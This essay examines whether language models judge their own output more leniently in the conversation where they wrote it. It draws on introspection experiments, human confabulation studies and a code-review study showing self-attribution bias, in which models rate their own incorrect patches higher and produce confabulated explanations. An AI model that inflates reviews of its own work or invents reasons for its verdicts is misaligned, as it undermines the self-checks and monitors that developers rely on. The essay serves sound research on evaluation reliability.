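# Does a Language Model Judge Its Own Work Differently When It Can See That It Wrote It? Context, Self-Evaluation and Rationalisation

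## What happens when a model is asked to judge its own work?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to judge text as well as write it. Often the model is judging text it wrote itself, such as a draft letter, a block of code or an answer to a factual question. Its judgment can differ depending on whether it gives it in the conversation where it wrote the text or in a new one.

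In an invented example, a woman asks a model for a four-line poem for her father, who is retiring after thirty years as a ferry pilot. The model writes one. She replies that the last line made her smile and asks whether the poem is any good. The model gives it 8 out of 10 for three reasons: the plain rhymes suit a working man's send-off, the ferry appears in all four lines, and the ending is warm without being sugary. The next day she opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in the poem and asks for a mark out of 10. This time the model gives it a 6, saying that the rhymes are predictable and the harbour image is worn out.

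The poem and the model are the same in both conversations, but the context differs. A model's context is all the text it has to work from when it produces its next words, including instructions, earlier turns and any documents. A new conversation that contains the poem, but not the exchange that produced it, is a fresh context. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since models pick their words partly at random and the second mark might have been a 7 on another try. Chance would be a less likely explanation if she repeated both conversations fifty times and the gap remained.

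### One conversation, one sequence of tokens

A language model receives a chat as a single string. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and whose it is. In the format OpenAI published for its open gpt-oss models, each message opens with a marker and a header that names a role, such as "user" or "assistant". To get a reply, the software ends the string with an assistant header, and the model continues from there. Mechanically, then, a model's "own words" are the tokens that follow an assistant header (the assistant turn), and the other person's words are the tokens that follow a user header (the user turn). These models also use roles to rank conflicting instructions, and a user message outranks an assistant message.

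Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. A mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it and never on those after it. Write *c* for everything that precedes the poem and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the poem's tokens. The activations at the *i*-th token are then

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*c*, *p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ)

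If *c* changes, every *h*ᵢ can change, even though the poem stays the same. In the daughter's first conversation, *c* contains her request and an assistant header, while in the second it contains little more than a user header. The model computes its mark from the activations *h*ᵢ and whatever follows the poem, so the two marks need not agree.

Models store part of this computation, the "keys" and "values" that attention reads, in a key-value cache so they don't have to recompute it for each new token. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can, in a later turn, use information that is in the cache but not in the text. They fixed the text of an opening exchange with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. While the model computed the cache for that exchange, they added a pattern of activations associated with a concept such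 as death or programming. They then removed the pattern and asked, in a new turn, whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt contained only the question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how earlier activations reach later turns, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Some of that shift may be general disturbance, since the model's answers to unrelated questions that it tends to get wrong also shifted, by up to 25.8 points. But the model's late layers often pointed to the right concept out of nine, which random noise would not produce. They never pointed to cats or bread, and the reason is unclear.

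In an ordinary conversation, where nobody alters the cache, the activations depend only on the tokens. The same model can therefore recompute the cache's contents from the same text, apart from rounding differences. Those contents can still include information that a reader would not find in the poem, such as candidate words that were never written.

### What a fresh context removes

A judge that sees only the four lines doesn't have the brief. It could not give the reason "The plain rhymes suit a working man's send-off", because the lines don't say whom the poem is for. A judge with the brief is better informed, so the 8 may well be the better mark. The judge without context also doesn't know that the daughter smiled. Her smile is evidence that the poem worked on a reader it was meant for, but it might equally push a model towards agreeing with her.

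The poem has also moved from the assistant turn to the user turn. The move adds no information about the poem's quality, so if it alone changes the mark, the mark depends on something other than the poem's merits.

The last thing lost is the model's activations from when it wrote the text, and how much they matter depends on whether they contain anything like a plan. Poetry is the best-studied case. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhymes before it starts a line. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model's internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers injected a different word there in 25 other poems, the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

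Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same thing in open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and did not find it. The most drastic test replaced the model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had another rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin reads the result as a limit on where the finding holds, and size does seem to matter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. The information was concentrated at the last word of the line and the line break, and within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families only the largest model showed it clearly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that altering the rhyme features changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models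 of 8 to 14 billion parameters, though these models did not write the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 open models, some with as few as 1 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with Jacopin's null result in small models. It is reasonable to assume that a large current model does some planning, but these experiments studied writing and did not test whether the model draws on that planning when it is later asked to grade its work.

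In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word, and made up an explanation for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect. So at least some models use activations from before an output when they answer questions about it. Those activations do not exist in a fresh context. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, and asking whether a model intended one odd word is very different from asking it to judge a poem.

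Even within the same conversation, a model may not see everything it wrote earlier. Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to remove this reasoning from the model's input once it has given its final answer, except for reasoning that accompanies calls to outside tools. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to its commercial models, likewise shows the visible text carrying over to the next turn without the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, however, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older ones keep it only for the turn in progress.

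Suppose the model used two pages of notes about metre to write the ferry poem. If the software then deletes the notes, the model has only the brief and the poem when it gives the 8. Its activations for the poem also differ from those it had while writing, because *c* no longer contains the notes.

### Four ways to ask

Researchers and developers put the question to a model in four basic arrangements.

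| Arrangement | Where the poem stands | What comes before the poem | Where the request for a mark comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn | In the assistant turn that the model is still writing | The brief | Before the poem, together with the brief |
| Later turn | In an earlier assistant turn | The brief | In a new user turn |
| Prefill | In an assistant turn, where someone else has placed it | Whatever the experimenter supplies | Usually in a new user turn |
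| Fresh context | In a user turn | Nothing, or a neutral introduction | In the same user turn |

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used similar prompts for computer code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Their same-turn prompt asks the model to generate a patch (a small change to a program) and then rate "your patch". Their fresh-context prompt introduces "a proposed code patch" and names no author. For the later turn, they record a patch, insert it as an earlier assistant message and ask the model to rate "the above patch". This is technically a prefill, but if the patch is the model's own and the messages around it are unchanged, the resulting text is identical to a real later turn and the model cannot tell them apart. If the model used hidden reasoning to write the patch, the two texts usually differ, because the reconstruction leaves that reasoning out.

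Prefills therefore differ in where their text came from. Text is on-policy if the model now judging it also generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model or a person. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The origin of a text is independent of the turn it appears in. The daughter's second conversation puts an on-policy poem in a user turn, and an experimenter could put a poem by Tennyson in the assistant turn.

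Models don't always treat text in the assistant turn as their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference stayed the same across seven rephrasings. They then planted text arguing for the other option in the hidden reasoning, in the opening words of the answer or in a complete earlier turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether anyone else had written any of its side of the conversation, it flagged between 9% and 35% of the planted passages, depending on where they were placed, and none of its genuine ones. In 28% of the trials with a planted earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference but still accepted the planted words as its own.

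An experiment that plants a stranger's poem in the assistant turn may thus underestimate the effect of the model having really written the poem. Planting text is also harder with Claude models from version 4.6 onwards, which reject a request that ends in a prefilled assistant turn, so an experimenter has to place the text in a completed earlier turn. Editing earlier turns can be a problem too, because Anthropic now ties hidden reasoning to the exact conversation that produced it. On new accounts using Claude Fable 5.1, a developer who edits an earlier message gets an error by default, or can choose to lose the reasoning that followed the edit.

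### Two separate questions

The ferry poem raises two questions, one about the rating and one about the reasons. The first is whether the rating depends on the context. Khullar and colleagues measure this by taking an item's rating when the conversation presents it as the model's own and subtracting the same item's rating in a fresh context. For the poem, that is 8 − 6 = 2. They call a shift in the item's favour self-attribution bias. In a case like the daughter's, however, some of the two points may come from the brief, which the fresh context lacks.

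The reasons a model gives for a rating may not be what produced it. The model praised the rhymes as plain in one conversation and faulted them as predictable in the other. The brief may really have turned a weakness into a strength. Or the rating may have come from something the model never mentioned, which would make the remark about rhymes a rationalisation, a stated reason that played no part in the verdict. We can't tell which happened from the size of the gap between the ratings. A model could give 8 in both conversations and offer reasons that had nothing to do with the rating either time, or it could give 8 and 6 and accurately report what moved it each time.

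Both questions matter in practice because models now check much of their own work. Coding agents review the changes they have just proposed, assistants rate the safety of an action before they carry it out, and developers use models to grade drafts and select training data, some of it written by the same model. The convenient way to get such a check is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, which takes one extra line. Khullar and colleagues point out that this also saves compute, because the reviewer can share the writer's key-value cache, while a fresh context has to process the work again from the start.

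## What separates a judgement from a rationalisation?

A rating is a judgement to the extent that it would change if the features of the work relevant to the question changed. If a model gives the ferry poem an 8 but would give it a 5 if the metre were broken in two lines, the 8 depends partly on the metre. If the model would give an 8 to any four-line poem that mentions a boat, the 8 is hardly a judgement of this poem. Most ratings probably fall somewhere in between.

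A stated reason is a rationalisation if the model produced it to fit a verdict it had already given, and what the reason describes had no part in producing that verdict. If the model would have given the 8 whatever the rhymes were like, its remark that the rhymes are plain is a rationalisation. The rhymes are plain, and plainness suits the occasion, but the remark is still false as an explanation of the mark. Psychologists call a false account of one's own reasons confabulation when the person giving it doesn't mean to deceive anybody.

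Since the mark and the reasons can each be sound or unsound, there are four combinations.

| | The reasons name what moved the mark | The reasons name something that had no part in it |
|---|---|---|
| **The mark depends on the poem** | The model marks the poem down for its worn harbour image and says so | The model marks the poem down for its limping metre and blames the harbour image |
| **The mark does not depend on the poem** | The model gives an 8 because the daughter sounded pleased, and admits it | The model gives an 8 because the daughter sounded pleased, and praises the rhymes |

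A mark can be right even if the model invented its reasons, which is easy to overlook. Proving that the harbour image had nothing to do with the low mark discredits only the stated reason. Conversely, a model that admits it was going by the daughter's mood is honest about its reason but no use as a critic.

A language model's success at a task doesn't always match the accuracy of its explanations. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave models two engineering tasks, compiler optimisation and the tuning of training settings. When the available measurements revealed little about the underlying causes, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When the measurements revealed a lot, the explanations were right more often than the actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations read equally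 well in both cases. However, they were about why a change to a program works, which is a different kind of claim from a model's account of why it gave a poem a 6.

### Reasons people cannot observe

The distinction is much older than language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

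People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the whole scene, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's filthy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts didn't detectably change how strongly the scene affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Literary critics often give reasons of this kind, such as "the detail of the crib makes the scene unbearable", and here the readers were wrong about their own reactions.

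Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a reaction by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how it came about. The best evidence comes from comparing participants with outsiders. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had superb grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who read no application, guessed how such details would influence someone.

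The participants' reports and the outsiders' guesses matched closely, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, both were also accurate, with the reports correlating 0.94 with the details' true effects and the guesses 0.98. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic they thought her and how flexible, the participants' reports were useless, correlating −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects. The participants did no better than people who had never seen the file.

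Nisbett and Wilson concede several limits to their studies. Position may have been only one cause among several, so a shopper who named another cause could have been right about it. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and some readers may have told the experimenters what they seemed to want. The studies also don't prove that people could never observe such processes, for instance with training or if someone interrupted them midway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply, goes further and argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about. This argument has some merit, since a shopper may report accurately that she noticed the sheerness of the last pair without knowing that its position made her notice it. But she would still be wrong to give the sheerness as the whole reason for her choice,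 and that is the claim that matters when someone asks for the reasons behind a mark.

The comparison with outsiders suggests a simple check for models. A researcher can give a second model the ferry poem and the mark of 8, but nothing else from the first model's answer, and ask why someone might have given that mark. If the second model's reasons are as convincing as the first model's, then how convincing the first model's reasons sound is no evidence that they influenced the mark.

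*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) argues that a model can predict what a person will choose, and write a rationale that a psychologist finds plausible, without having identified why the person chose it. Before crediting the model with an explanation, researchers have to specify exactly what it is supposed to explain, then find evidence that would come out differently if the model had merely learned to predict the choice and written a story to fit. The argument carries over to a model's account of its own marks, though a model might have access to its own activations that it could never have to a stranger's mind. That makes story-writing less obviously the default explanation, but researchers still have to rule it out.

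### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

The stockings study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but it can't show that position influenced any particular shopper, who might have chosen the right-most pair anyway. An experiment that uses a card trick avoids this problem.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the fifteen, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they claimed in a later interview to have noticed. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between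 similar ones.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made as readily as one they had. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the two sets of explanations. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Those reasons cannot have produced the choice, so they are clearly rationalisations, though the choice itself may have been a good judgement of the two faces.

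However, some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph now in front of them. Their original choice was still influencing their explanations. Many other reasons would have suited either face, so nobody can tell whether they came from the original choice or were made up to fit the new photograph.

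The study by Johansson and colleagues shows that tone, detail and confidence are poor guides to whether a reason is real. They also raise the possibility that confabulation is the normal case and that a report's truthfulness must be argued for. Their data don't establish this, because the raters would also have found no difference if ordinary reports were mostly accurate and people were good at making up fluent substitutes.

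The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. The researchers then secretly switched the samples and asked the shoppers to taste their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present the method as a way to continue work that Nisbett and Wilson began and nobody had taken up. An experimenter can run the same test on a language model by altering the record of its answers.

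### Reasons that come before the choice

So far the reasons have come after the verdict. Asking for them beforehand does something different.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones with cats or cartoon animals. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other half wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters out of 9 and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose while the experimenter was out of the room.

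Of the 21 students who had not written reasons, 20 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had. Students who had written reasons also rated a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon higher (an average of 6.2, compared with 3.9) and the Monet lower (6.6, compared with 7.5). About 25 days later, an experimenter telephoned the students and asked questions such as whether the poster was on the wall and how much money it would take to buy it back. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

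Wilson and colleagues think it is hard to say what is charming about a Monet but easy to explain the joke in a cat poster. On their account, the students wrote down the reasons they could put into words, adopted the attitude those reasons implied, and drifted back to their usual taste once the reasons had faded. The attitude in a student's written reasons matched her ratings very closely (an average correlation of 0.93). The evidence is weakest for the drift back. Only one student in the comparison group had taken a humorous poster, so the experiment can't clearly show that the students who regretted their choice were the ones who had talked themselves into a cat poster. The researchers also expect the effect only where the reasons that come to mind conflict with the first reaction. The effect seemed weaker among students who had taken more art courses, and the researchers doubt that giving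 reasons would stop anyone from liking a can opener.

By the definition above, the students' reasons were not rationalisations, because they came before the choice and changed it. But they led to choices that the students liked less a month later and, if the study's interpretation is right, they were a bad account of why the students had liked the posters in the first place. A reason can therefore influence a verdict and make it worse.

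The reasons a model writes can influence its mark only if they come before it, because the model can attend only to earlier text. Reasons written first can affect the mark in the way the students' lists influenced the students. A reviewer who wants the reasons to count should ask for them first, but shouldn't assume that the mark will be better.

### Can a rationalisation be useful?

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalisation has a useful function. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social custom, which can hold information that the person has never put into words. A cook who salts aubergines because her mother did may later decide that she does it to draw out the water. This was not her original reason, but it is roughly true, and she can now apply it to courgettes. Cushman calls this a useful fiction because it credits reasoning to a process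 that involved none, but can improve the reasoning that follows.

*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a published reply to Cushman, accepts that rationalising may reach intuitions that are otherwise unavailable, but objects that he goes too far in claiming that it is mostly right on average. Whether it helps depends on the domain, and in many important ones it probably doesn't. Stafford's reply, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how well established the phenomenon is. Cushman's claim should at least be testable, because if it is right, people who rationalise more should plan better afterwards.

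Even if Cushman is right about people, a rationalisation can be useful without giving the real reason for a judgement. Suppose the model marked the ferry poem down for its metre but gave the harbour image as the reason. The daughter might replace the image and get a better poem, but she would be wrong to expect a higher mark. A developer using the model's reasons to find out what it responds to would learn something false.

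### When does a self-report count as introspection?

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Both conditions are necessary. A report might be accurate by luck, as when participants in the job-application study said that good grades had made the applicant seem clever. They were right, but someone who had never opened the file would have said the same. A report might also have a causal link but be inaccurate. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the model's claim to have meant the word depended on its earlier activations, but it invented the story it told to support the claim.

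The condition is deliberately modest. A model can meet it without being conscious and without direct knowledge of its own states that only it could have. Comșa and Shanahan allow that a model might work out its own states much as it would someone else's.

Their example of a failure resembles the ferry poem. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It produced six rhyming lines and then a six-step account of brainstorming words, picturing the animals on the savanna, thinking about the sound of a trumpeting elephant, settling on a theme, choosing a rhyme scheme, and revising. The revision step included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. It also did not reason privately before answering, so it could not have revised anything.

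Comșa and Shanahan think that in the rest of its account the model was far more likely to be imitating how human writers talk about their work than describing its own process. Its training data contain many examples of such talk. They allow that, read charitably, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely describe activations that represent elephants, and that the rhymes in the opening lines did help cause the later rhymes.

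That verdict is probably right about the reading aloud. It is less secure about the brainstorming, because it rests on what a model would plausibly do, and nobody looked inside this one. Anthropic's researchers found candidate rhymes inside a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is somewhat like a poet jotting down words. Even if Gemini did something similar, it could have described that step accurately by drawing on interviews with poets in its training data rather than on the process itself. Plausibility is an unreliable test of a self-report, whether the report sounds too good or too human to be true.

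Their example of a success involves the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, remarked that this was simple and factual, and concluded that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and concluded that its temperature was high. The model had no direct access to the setting, but the setting still had a causal effect on its conclusion by shaping the sentence it was judging. The paper offers these examples as illustrations and doesn't measure accuracy, and the model sometimes got the temperature wrong.

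Anyone who read the two sentences could have made the same guess. The example therefore meets Comșa and Shanahan's condition without showing privileged access, as they would accept. So a model in a fresh context could also say something accurate about how the ferry poem came about, just by reading it.

They are wary of a model's reports about an earlier turn, because a developer can give one model another's conversation history and it will continue as if it had written the other's words. It is then unclear which model would be introspecting. They therefore asked for the poem and the report in a single reply. The worry is justified when the history comes from another model, but it is much weaker when the same model wrote the history and nothing, such as hidden reasoning, has been removed from it.

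### Two inferences that fail

These definitions let us separate two conclusions that people are likely to draw from the daughter's experience. Let *r*(*p*, *c*) be the average mark that a model gives to a poem *p* in a context *c*. How far *r* is a judgement depends on what happens to it when *p* changes and *c* stays fixed. The daughter instead kept *p* fixed while *c* changed.

**"The verdict changed with the context, so it was a rationalisation."** This argument has three premises: the poem was the same both times, the marks differed, and a judgement depends only on the poem. The conclusion is that at least one of the marks was not a judgement, and the reasons for it were made up.

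The poem was the same, and enough repetitions would settle whether the marks really differ. But a judgement also depends on what the poem is for. The question "is this any good?" means something different for a poem that will go into an anthology than for one that somebody will read out at a retirement party. The first conversation contained the brief, which makes plain rhymes a merit. A human editor who learned the occasion would change her mark too, and nobody would accuse her of rationalising.

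Suppose, then, that the contexts don't differ in any relevant way, and that the model adds two points to anything in its own turn. In an invented case, it gives three poems 8, 7 and 5 in the conversations where it wrote them, and 6, 5 and 3 in fresh ones. Each mark is *r*(*p*, *c*) = *q*(*p*) + *b*(*c*), where *q* depends only on the poem and *b* is 2 in the first context and 0 in the second. The two extra points are a bias, and with a pass mark of 7 they would let two poems pass that would otherwise fail. But within each context the differences between the marks depend only on the poems, so the model could still be judging them even though nothing justifies the extra points.

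We also can't infer from a poor mark that the model's stated reasons are false. If a model gave an 8 because the daughter sounded pleased, and said so, it would have judged poorly but reported its reason accurately.

An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model judged the poem on its merits, because comparing marks across contexts can only reveal influences that come from the context. A model that gives every poem an 8 will give the ferry poem an 8 in both conversations. A model with a fixed preference for its own style, known as self-preference, will also give the same mark in both, because the style is part of the poem and is still there in the fresh context.

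Style is a feature of the work, and the mark would change if the style did, so the definition of a judgement has to mention features that bear on the question. If the daughter had asked which poem sounded most like the model's usual manner, a taste for that manner would have been useful. But she asked whether the poem was good, and familiar phrasing doesn't bear on that, even if the model prefers it as consistently as the shoppers would presumably have preferred the stockings on the right.

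The marks could also be equal because two influences cancel out. For example, the brief might raise the mark by a point while something else in the conversation lowers it by a point. Someone has to change the poem to find out whether either mark is a judgement.

### Isn't everything a model says about its output post hoc?

A sceptic might object that the distinction is useless because all the model's reasons are rationalisations. The model writes its score of 8 before it writes the reasons, and a later event can't cause an earlier one.

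The objection confuses two meanings of "post hoc". Every explanation of a finished verdict is post hoc in the sense that it comes afterwards, including a judge's written opinion and a witness's testimony. The sense that matters here is that someone made up the reason to fit the verdict. The model wrote "the harbour image is worn out" after it gave the poem a 6, so that sentence cannot have caused the mark. But the model had processed the image itself before it wrote any number. If removing the image would have raised the mark, the sentence identifies a real cause, even though the model wrote it afterwards.

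The sceptic has a better argument, which is that even when the sentence names a real cause, the model may have guessed it. This is quite possible, and Nisbett and Wilson believed it of people who get their reasons right. Such a reason would not be a rationalisation, because the image did play a part, but it would fail Comșa and Shanahan's causal condition, and the model would deserve no trust the next time the true cause was an unlikely one. Still, only experiments, not the order of the words, can establish that models arrive at their explanations this way.

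The reasons don't always come after the mark. A user can ask for them first, as Wilson and colleagues did with the posters, and many models now write hidden reasoning before they answer. The sceptic's argument from timing doesn't apply in those cases, though the model may already have been going to give an 8 before it wrote any reasons.

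## Do models rate their own output higher while it is still in the conversation?

The ferry poem is a poor test of this question because only one of the two conversations contained the brief, and nobody can say for certain what mark the poem deserves. Code largely avoids both problems, since a judge can be given the task along with the code, and running the code shows whether it works. Khullar and colleagues used code for the central part of their study, a preprint from March 2026. Their study is the most direct measurement available of how a model's rating of its own text depends on where that text appears.

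### The same patch in three places

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports ("issues") from open-source software projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. A model received an issue and the project's files and wrote a patch in a single attempt. A patch counted as correct if it passed the tests. The model also rated how correct the patch was and gave a short explanation.

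It did so in the same turn, in a later turn (which the paper calls "previous turn") and in a fresh context. All three use the same rubric, in which a 1 or 2 means that the patch fails to address the issue and a 9 or 10 means that it should pass every test.

The bias is the rating a patch gets in the model's own turn minus the rating the same patch gets in a fresh context, so any general preference for its own coding style cancels out. The researchers also tried other wordings of the fresh-context prompt, such as "judge this fairly" or a statement that another model had written the patch, and the ratings changed little.

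Khullar and colleagues report the effect in every model they studied, though not in every combination of model and setting. They give the number of models as ten but name eleven: three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1), two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B) and six from OpenAI (GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two of gpt-oss).

### Wrong patches gained more than right ones

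Khullar and colleagues use a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separate correct patches from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, but fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn. Out of 100 such pairs, the model would put about 1 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in a later turn and 11 in the same turn.

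The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for wrong patches than for right ones when the patches appeared in the model's own turn. Invented ratings for three right and three wrong patches show why the unequal increase matters.

| | Right patches | Wrong patches | Average wrong minus average right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 9, 8, 7 | 5, 4, 3 | −4 | 1 |
| Every patch gains a point | 10, 9, 8 | 6, 5, 4 | −4 | 1 |
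| Only wrong patches gain | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 6, 5 | −1.7 | 0.83 |

Suppose a developer accepts any patch rated 6 or more in a fresh context. If every patch's rating rises by the same amount, the developer can raise the pass mark to 7 and the same three patches will pass. If only the wrong patches' ratings rise, no pass mark separates the right patches from the wrong ones, because at 7 a wrong patch passes and at 9 two of the right ones fail. The developer can't subtract the increase either, because its size depends on whether the patch is wrong, which is what the developer was using the rating to find out.

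The three poems each gained two points in their own conversations, so the increase was uniform. For code, the increase is larger when the patch is worse, so the model's ratings of its own patches are higher and also distinguish less well between good and bad patches.

The scale itself could explain some of this pattern. A patch rated 9 in a fresh context can gain only one point, while a patch rated 4 can gain six, so even a uniform bias towards approval would raise mostly the scores of bad patches. Khullar and colleagues do not separate this effect from a specific leniency towards mistakes. The ratings lose the same information either way, but a finer scale would help only if the cap at 10 is the cause.

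### The rise is largest for the model's own text

Asking for a rating in a follow-up question might raise the ratings of any code, regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Khullar and colleagues had the models rate one another's patches as well as their own. The rise in ratings from the fresh context to the later turn was largest when a model judged its own patch, and it often disappeared when the model judged another's. A similar comparison using short stories showed the same tendency.

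This is the study's best evidence that authorship matters, and it means that placing text in the assistant turn is usually not enough by itself to raise the model's rating of it. The model has to be responding to something in its own text that other models' text lacks, whether it recognises the text as its own or merely finds it familiar. Models process their own text differently in at least one measurable way. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions were less spread out after text it had generated than after other models' text, and that placing text in the assistant turn narrowed them further.

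The main text presents the grids as a plain comparison between the fresh and later-turn formats, but an appendix says the researchers told the judge when another model had written the text. If they did, the small effects off the diagonal may be partly due to that statement.

### Why a fixed test set misses it

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding assistant can check its own patches. She collects 200 patches from various sources and runs the tests to see which work. She then puts each patch in an assistant turn and asks the assistant to rate it in a follow-up question. The ratings separate working patches from broken ones almost perfectly. She finds no difference between these ratings and ratings from fresh contexts, so she chooses the follow-up question because it is cheaper. She then sets a pass mark that almost no broken patch reaches.

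Once the assistant is in use, it rates its own patches. Its wrong patches get higher ratings than the wrong patches in her collection did, and some reach the pass mark. Her test could not have detected this, because the collection was off-policy and the bias is mostly on-policy.

Khullar and colleagues report figures consistent with this explanation. The AUROC for off-policy code was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for on-policy code. However, the comparison seems to change the judge as well as whether the code is the judge's own. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in the on-policy case, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the off-policy case. Claude Sonnet 4 might just be a more reliable judge. (The main text contradicts the caption and names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge in both cases.) The grids don't have this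 problem, since every judge in them rates both its own text and other models' text. They support the warning about fixed test sets better than the AUROCs do, although they show average ratings and not how well a judge separates right from wrong.

### Telling the model who wrote the text

Pasting a patch into a new conversation and adding "you wrote this" reveals little of the bias. This is explicit attribution, a direct statement of who the author is. An earlier assistant turn conveys authorship only by its position, which is implicit attribution. Khullar and colleagues showed models flawed patches in a fresh context and told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For any given model, the average ratings under these conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings of the same patches shifted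 much more when the patches appeared in the model's own turn.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that identical texts scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when labelled "self" than when labelled "other" on all four qualities that the judges rated, including originality. The average was about 4.9 with the "self" label and 4.5 with the "other" label. The text's actual author made no detectable difference. So a label can move ratings in a consistent direction, and a shift that looks small beside the effect of position may still be large enough to change the winner when two competitors are close.

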